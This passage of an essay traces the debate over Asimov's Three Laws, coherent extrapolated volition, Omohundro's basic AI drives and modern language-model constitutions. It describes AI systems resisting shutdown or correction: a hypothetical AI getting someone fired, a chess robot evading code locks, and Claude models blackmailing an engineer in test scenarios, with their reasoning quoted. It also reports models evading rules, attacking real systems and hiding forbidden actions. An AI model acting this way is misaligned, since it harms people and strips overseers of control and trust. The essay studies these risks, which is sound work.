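Ames had feared protection from harm "both physical and mental". In a reply to the essay, a reader called base_chakra objected that what counts as mental harm depends on culture. Many American conservatives, for example, think that pictures of nudity damage children, while others think such pictures are important for growing up well. A robot that follows one of these standards to protect one person may harm another person by the other standard. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, made a related point in the University of Memphis survey. He said that forcibly restraining a child who is doing something dangerous can be good behaviour in a parent, but people might regard it as harm if a stranger did it.

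Mark-t's robot would be much more pleasant to be around than the one Ames feared. However, its judgement about human welfare would make it safe, and the 61 words of the Laws would contribute little. The institute wanted designers to concentrate on that kind of judgement.

### Whether smarter robots would be safer

A Slashdot user called CommieLib suggested amending the First Law so that a robot must prevent harm only "as far as the robot can imagine". He concluded that smarter robots would be safer, because they would foresee danger more accurately.

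This is plausible for accidents, since a robot that can predict where a falling crate will land is a better workmate. But another reader replied that the most intelligent robots in Asimov's stories were the most likely to arrive at the Zeroth Law. Better foresight also gives a robot more harms to prevent. Instead of stopping a cyclist only when a lorry is coming, a more intelligent robot could consider the risks of the next forty years of cycling.

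In May, Tymes had described a worse case, in which an AI might have reason to believe that its deactivation would be among the greatest possible harms to humanity. The Zeroth Law would then justify acting first against anyone who might try to switch it off, preferably without violence, for instance by getting that person fired from an influential job. The AI would be following its rules throughout, though such a plan would take considerable foresight.

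Sloman was more optimistic, writing that more intelligent machines would be less likely to act from greed, nationalism or religious intolerance because they would have "far better goals to pursue". His e-mail does not explain why intelligence should bring better goals. *On I, Robot and Machine Intelligence* takes the opposite view. It argues that human morals come mainly from human genes and are not a natural result of being clever, and that a designer could even accidentally build a machine that enjoyed killing.

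On Physics Forums, the first person to answer Ontoplankton warned that people lose control of anything they allow to become smarter than themselves. Ontoplankton agreed and concluded, as the institute did, that designers should make an AI that wants to be nice and can work out "the spirit, rather than the letter" of rules like Asimov's. A newcomer who doubted that anyone could keep it nice was told that perfection was unnecessary, and that if some people are good enough to be trusted with the future, an AI could be too. This argument makes such an AI conceivable but gives no method for building or recognising one.

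### Bugs and rules nobody can write

Programmers had the more practical worry that the code would contain bugs. A Slashdot user called Cavio pointed out that the software industry could not even prevent buffer overruns, a common error in which a program writes data outside the memory set aside for it. He saw no reason to expect flawless code for three very abstract rules. Another reader imagined a robot whose concern for human safety was accidentally multiplied by a negative number, so that it tried to kill as many people as possible.

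Others doubted that anyone could write the code. A user called pavon asked how a robot was supposed to judge whether a new action in a new situation would hurt somebody, when people often can't. He expected useful robots to arrive long before robots able to follow the Laws, and wanted practical safety measures for the robots built in the meantime. *On I, Robot and Machine Intelligence* gives the example of a factory arm that must not kill anyone. If its programmers are cautious, it stops all the time, and if they are optimistic, it may slice a worker in half before it detects anyone.

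A former employee of an industrial robot company wrote on Slashdot that engineers had, in practice, swapped the Second and Third Laws, so that a robot protected itself before it obeyed, because people so often gave robots self-destructive orders. Human safety still came first. The company considered freezing a less serious fault than moving unexpectedly, because a sudden movement was much more likely to hurt somebody. David Bourne, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly said in the University of Memphis survey that most robots reject commands to move faster or push harder than their design allows.

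Some Slashdot readers answered that the programmers had missed the point, since the Laws were a useful way to talk about ethics even if nobody could implement them perfectly. These readers defended the stories adequately but conceded the campaign's point that the Laws could not guide real AI.

The worry about bugs is also awkward for the institute, because a misplaced minus sign would be at least as dangerous in a Friendly AI's goal system as in the First Law. The institute assumed in its design principles that nobody could restrain such a machine by force if it went wrong. The factory robots stopped moving whenever there was doubt, a cruder protection that did not require them to understand anything.

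## Fixed rules and their alternatives from 2004 to 2026

In May 2004, while the institute was recruiting volunteers for the campaign, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that instead of following rules, an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Early critics knew the idea as "collective volition".

### Acting on what people would want

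Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is box B, which Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him.

The AI would make the same kind of correction for all of humanity, and would correct for more than missing facts. It would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed, which is what "coherent" means. The strength and clarity of wishes would count as well as the number of people who held them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. If the wishes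 were too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why the Three Laws, or any set of commandments, are the wrong design. One resembles the point about "harm" in Anissimov's glossary entry: commandments rely on human emotions and common sense, which a machine built from scratch lacks. The other reason concerns whatever the list leaves out. Let *U* stand for everything people care about, written as a sum of many parts, and let *V* be a rough copy of the first ten:

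*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*₂₄₅

*V* = *V*₁ + *V*₂ + … + *V*₁₀

An AI that maximises *V* gives no weight to the other 235 parts. Suppose, hypothetically, that one future scores 10 on the listed values and 90 on the rest, while another scores 10.1 and 0. People would much prefer the first, which totals 100 against 10.1, but the AI picks the second. Yudkowsky's example of the result is an AI that keeps people from harm but sacrifices their liberty, which is what Ames feared.

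Unlike the surviving quotations from the campaign's essays, this argument applies to lists nobody has written yet. But it assumes that the list contains the AI's only goals and that the AI pursues them as hard as it can. It is much weaker against a rule that only forbids a few actions.

Yudkowsky also complained that people who proposed moral principles for AI never asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. He intended extrapolated volition only as a first procedure, which would work out what procedure people would prefer and then replace itself, or shut down if people would not want such an AI at all.

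The proposal lacks a method for getting from Fred's brain to Fred's volition. Yudkowsky calls this step "something complicated" and admits that naming it achieves nothing, since the same name could apply to a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving leaves. He also says he might abandon the idea in 2005.

Coherent extrapolated volition also doesn't rule out an overprotective AI. A cyclist who understands the risks and still wants to ride should presumably be free to go. Yet Yudkowsky also thought that a genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish, and then granted it because Fred would not listen, would be little better than a murderer. The AI's prediction would determine whether the cyclist's case resembles Fred's. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia entry, reserves the proposal for people who are "extremely confident"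 that they can give an AI complicated goals.

### Hibbard's objections

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was already criticising the institute before the campaign. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that the guidelines' most basic error was to neglect politics. He expected the most powerful AIs to belong to corporations and governments, which would give them values that served profit or power, whatever the researchers intended. He thought only a public movement and a regulator with the power to monitor AI projects could prevent this. He also objected that the guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. The institute's supporters made the same complaint about the word "harm" in the Three Laws.

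Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, granted that the new theory had removed those undefined terms but doubted that humanity's extrapolated wishes would ever converge. If they did not, the institute's AI would decline to act, and nothing would stop someone else from building a different one. He also found it hard to imagine a small charity beating Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. This is a serious objection to the institute's strategy but a weaker one to its goal, since a regulator would still have to decide what values to require.

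Yudkowsky had warned that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard, who planned to train AI on human happiness, replied that this assumed a superintelligence would be worse than ordinary people at telling a human from a doll. But an AI could know that a smiley face is not a happy person and still make smiley faces, if training had left it with a goal that they satisfy. The same disagreement arose again nearly twenty years later over language models.

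Hibbard is least convincing when he uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to suggest that an AI with provably stable goals would have to be less capable than people. But proving one property of a program does not require the program to do all its thinking inside the same formal system.

In 2011 the website Singularity Hub charged that Friendly AI was just the Three Laws under a new name. The charge has some merit, since "do what people would want" is also a single instruction that ranks above everything else. But Asimov's engineers wrote the content of their Laws themselves, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the content to come from people and to change as they did.

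### Laws for the makers of robots

Engineers who worked with real robots had more immediate problems. In 2009 Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University mentioned "3 Laws Unsafe" as an effort to counter public expectations after the film. They had a different complaint about the First Law, which is that it makes the robot responsible for safety. Legally a robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever built it, set it up or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods proposed three replacements:

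- People may put a robot to work only if the humans and machines involved are, as a team, as safe and ethical as the strictest laws and professional codes demand.
- A robot must treat people according to their roles. It might ignore a hacker, for example, or ask someone to have a superior confirm an order.
- A robot must have enough independence to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly when someone else needs to take it.

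Only the first of these is directly about people, but all three specify what designers should build. Murphy and Woods wanted robots to carry recorders like an aircraft's black box and to have a planned response to losing their radio signal. An inspector can check for both features without first defining "harm" for a machine. However, the scheme relies on people being able to take back control, which the institute did not expect to work with a superintelligent machine.

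### Why an AI might work around a rule

By 2011 even people who followed the institute had trouble finding its case against rules. In *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* (2011), a user of LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded, asked where anyone had set out the argument against adding rules like Asimov's. The user had skimmed Yudkowsky's major articles and not found it. *Creating Friendly AI* makes the argument in its discussion of the "Adversarial Swamp", but someone who replied had looked there and missed it.

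The user had also tried a paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that intelligent systems with harmless goals can still do harm unless people design them carefully. His example, as Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, is a robot that only wants to win at chess:

1. The robot chooses whatever actions it expects to lead to the most wins.
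2. Better software would help it win every future game, so it has a reason to rewrite its own code.
3. If its designers lock the code, the lock stands between the robot and its goal, and becomes one more problem to solve.
4. If they instead give it a revulsion against changing its code, it can build another machine to do the new computations, or add a layer of software on top and change that.

For the same reason, the robot would try to acquire more computing power and energy and would resist being switched off, since it can't win games while it is off. It would also protect its goal from being changed, much as Yudkowsky's Gandhi would refuse to become evil.

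That last step complicates the case against rules, because it implies that a robot will treat a rule outside its goal as an obstacle but will defend a rule that is part of its goal.

The LessWrong discussion explored this distinction with a machine that wants to make paperclips. If a rule limits it to 10,000 a day, it might delete the rule, build a second machine without it, or make giant paperclips that fall apart into small ones. Another commenter proposed putting the limit into the goal. Suppose the limit is ten a day and *n* is the number of paperclips the machine makes in a day:

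- With an outside rule, the value to the machine is *n*, and the rule blocks any *n* above 10.
- With a built-in limit, the value is the smaller of *n* and 10.

In the first case an eleventh paperclip is still worth having, which gives the machine a reason to look for a way around the rule, but in the second it is worth nothing. The same commenter nevertheless expected the machine to wipe out all life to prevent any interference with its ten paperclips a day.

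Making a rule part of a machine's goal therefore keeps the machine from evading the rule, but the rule may still omit some harms. A machine with the goal of never committing murder could still freeze everyone alive. A longer list of rules might cover that case, but its writers would still be limited by their foresight and their own morals, just as ancient Romans would not have thought to forbid slavery.

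One commenter in the discussion argued that safeguards should be judged by how much they change the probability of disaster. By that standard, a rule can be worth having even if a sufficiently clever machine could get around it. A well-designed safeguard might, for instance, make the AI distrust any plan that seemed extraordinarily valuable and ask a human about it.

*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* accuses Omohundro of believing that every AI will become a psychopath, no matter how well people design it. This is unfair, because the sentence it quotes from him begins "Without special precautions". A better objection is that Omohundro's argument describes a machine that pursues one goal as hard as possible, and the AI systems companies later built do not obviously work that way.

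### Written principles for language models

Developers create a modern language model by training a network on an enormous amount of text and then training it further to behave as they want, rather than by writing a goal system. Some base this later training on a constitution, a document in ordinary language that sets out how the model should behave and why.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec both combine a few absolute prohibitions with a much larger body of principles and explanations. Anthropic's prohibitions restrict only what Claude itself does. For example, Claude must never help create weapons capable of mass casualties or assist an attack with them, but it does not have to do everything in its power to prevent one. The prohibitions therefore have no equivalent of Asimov's inaction clause, and Claude can always obey all of them at once by declining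 to act. The Model Spec's order of priority mainly ranks the sources of instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the businesses that use its models, then the user's.

Google DeepMind applied the idea to robots in 2025. Its researchers used AI to draft and amend robot constitutions, drawing on material such as hospital injury reports. They tested the constitutions on a set of hazardous situations they called the ASIMOV benchmark. The AI-generated constitutions matched human judgements more closely than those written by people.

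Anthropic has also tested whether explanations make a difference. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the Claude 4 models from blackmailing engineers, which they sometimes did in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They concluded that most of the earlier safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, so when a model had to act by itself, it fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on. Much of the material about AIs in that text was probably science fiction in which they behave badly, a plot Asimov was already tired of in 1940.

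The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each did something seriously wrong in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Training material | Amount | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
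| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethics and values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of those examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice is the most interesting result because training on it changed what the AI did when it faced a dilemma of its own, even though the person in the conversation had the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to match the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers omitted that step, the rate rose to 19%.

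In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its behaviour.

These results support the point in Anissimov's 2004 essay that a machine may misapply a law if it does not understand the reason for it. They do not show that principles work better than rules, because the experiment compared correct behaviour with and without reasons, and nobody trained a model on the Three Laws for comparison. The scenarios were also fictional, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

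Anthropic's own staff have since been less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside the models, also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on the test scenarios did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. But Lindsey wrote seven months later, after Anthropic had been using the better methods on its main models for some time.

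### Understanding a value and acting on it

In 2004, critics of the Laws could say that no programmer knew how to define "harm". Now anyone can describe a situation to a language model and ask whether it involves harm, and the answer is usually sensible. Some people think this removes much of that worry.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, had described two difficulties: producing a function that could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and making an AI care about that function. He wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 had come close to overcoming the first, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good. He concluded that MIRI should now expect alignment, the task of getting AI to pursue the right goals, to be easier than it had thought, though he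 did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

Part of his evidence was a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and explained that the instructions had left out other things Mickey cared about, but language models rarely make that kind of mistake.

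MIRI answered that it had never expected an advanced AI to have trouble understanding people. Soares recalled others arguing that an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, "but the hard bit is in making it care". But his colleague Rob Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early.

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal gives each side some support. In the passage about the 235 missing values, he treats writing down human values as a real obstacle, as Barnett says. The smiley-face example involves an AI that acquires the wrong goal in training, which is a failure to care. He also ranks choosing something good for the AI to do as easier than building a framework that does not wipe out humanity. A year after his post, Barnett still held his view but regretted the careless wording that had led many readers to think he was accusing MIRI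 of predicting an AI that could not understand people.

The blackmail experiments provide more direct evidence. In one scenario, an AI tasked with serving American interests learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Kutasov and colleagues quote typical reasoning from a model that chose blackmail. The model recognised that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", called this a grey area, and went ahead because it could not serve American interests once wiped. Omohundro's chess robot would have reasoned similarly. A model given the training on ethical advice considered five options and accepted the shutdown.

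The first model's understanding was therefore not enough to make it behave well, as MIRI would have predicted. But a fairly small amount of further training in ordinary language fixed this, which fits better with Barnett's optimism, at least for present models.

The argument has since shifted to more powerful systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub considers most current models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus over that of an average human, but he remains very worried about future models. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book in September 2025 arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

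In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) focuses on situations in which an AI that turned against people would succeed. His plan is to first ensure that the AI follows instructions where failure would be safe. That good behaviour must then carry over to situations where failure would be dangerous. Developers cannot use trial and error there, because a single failure could leave them no chance to try again.
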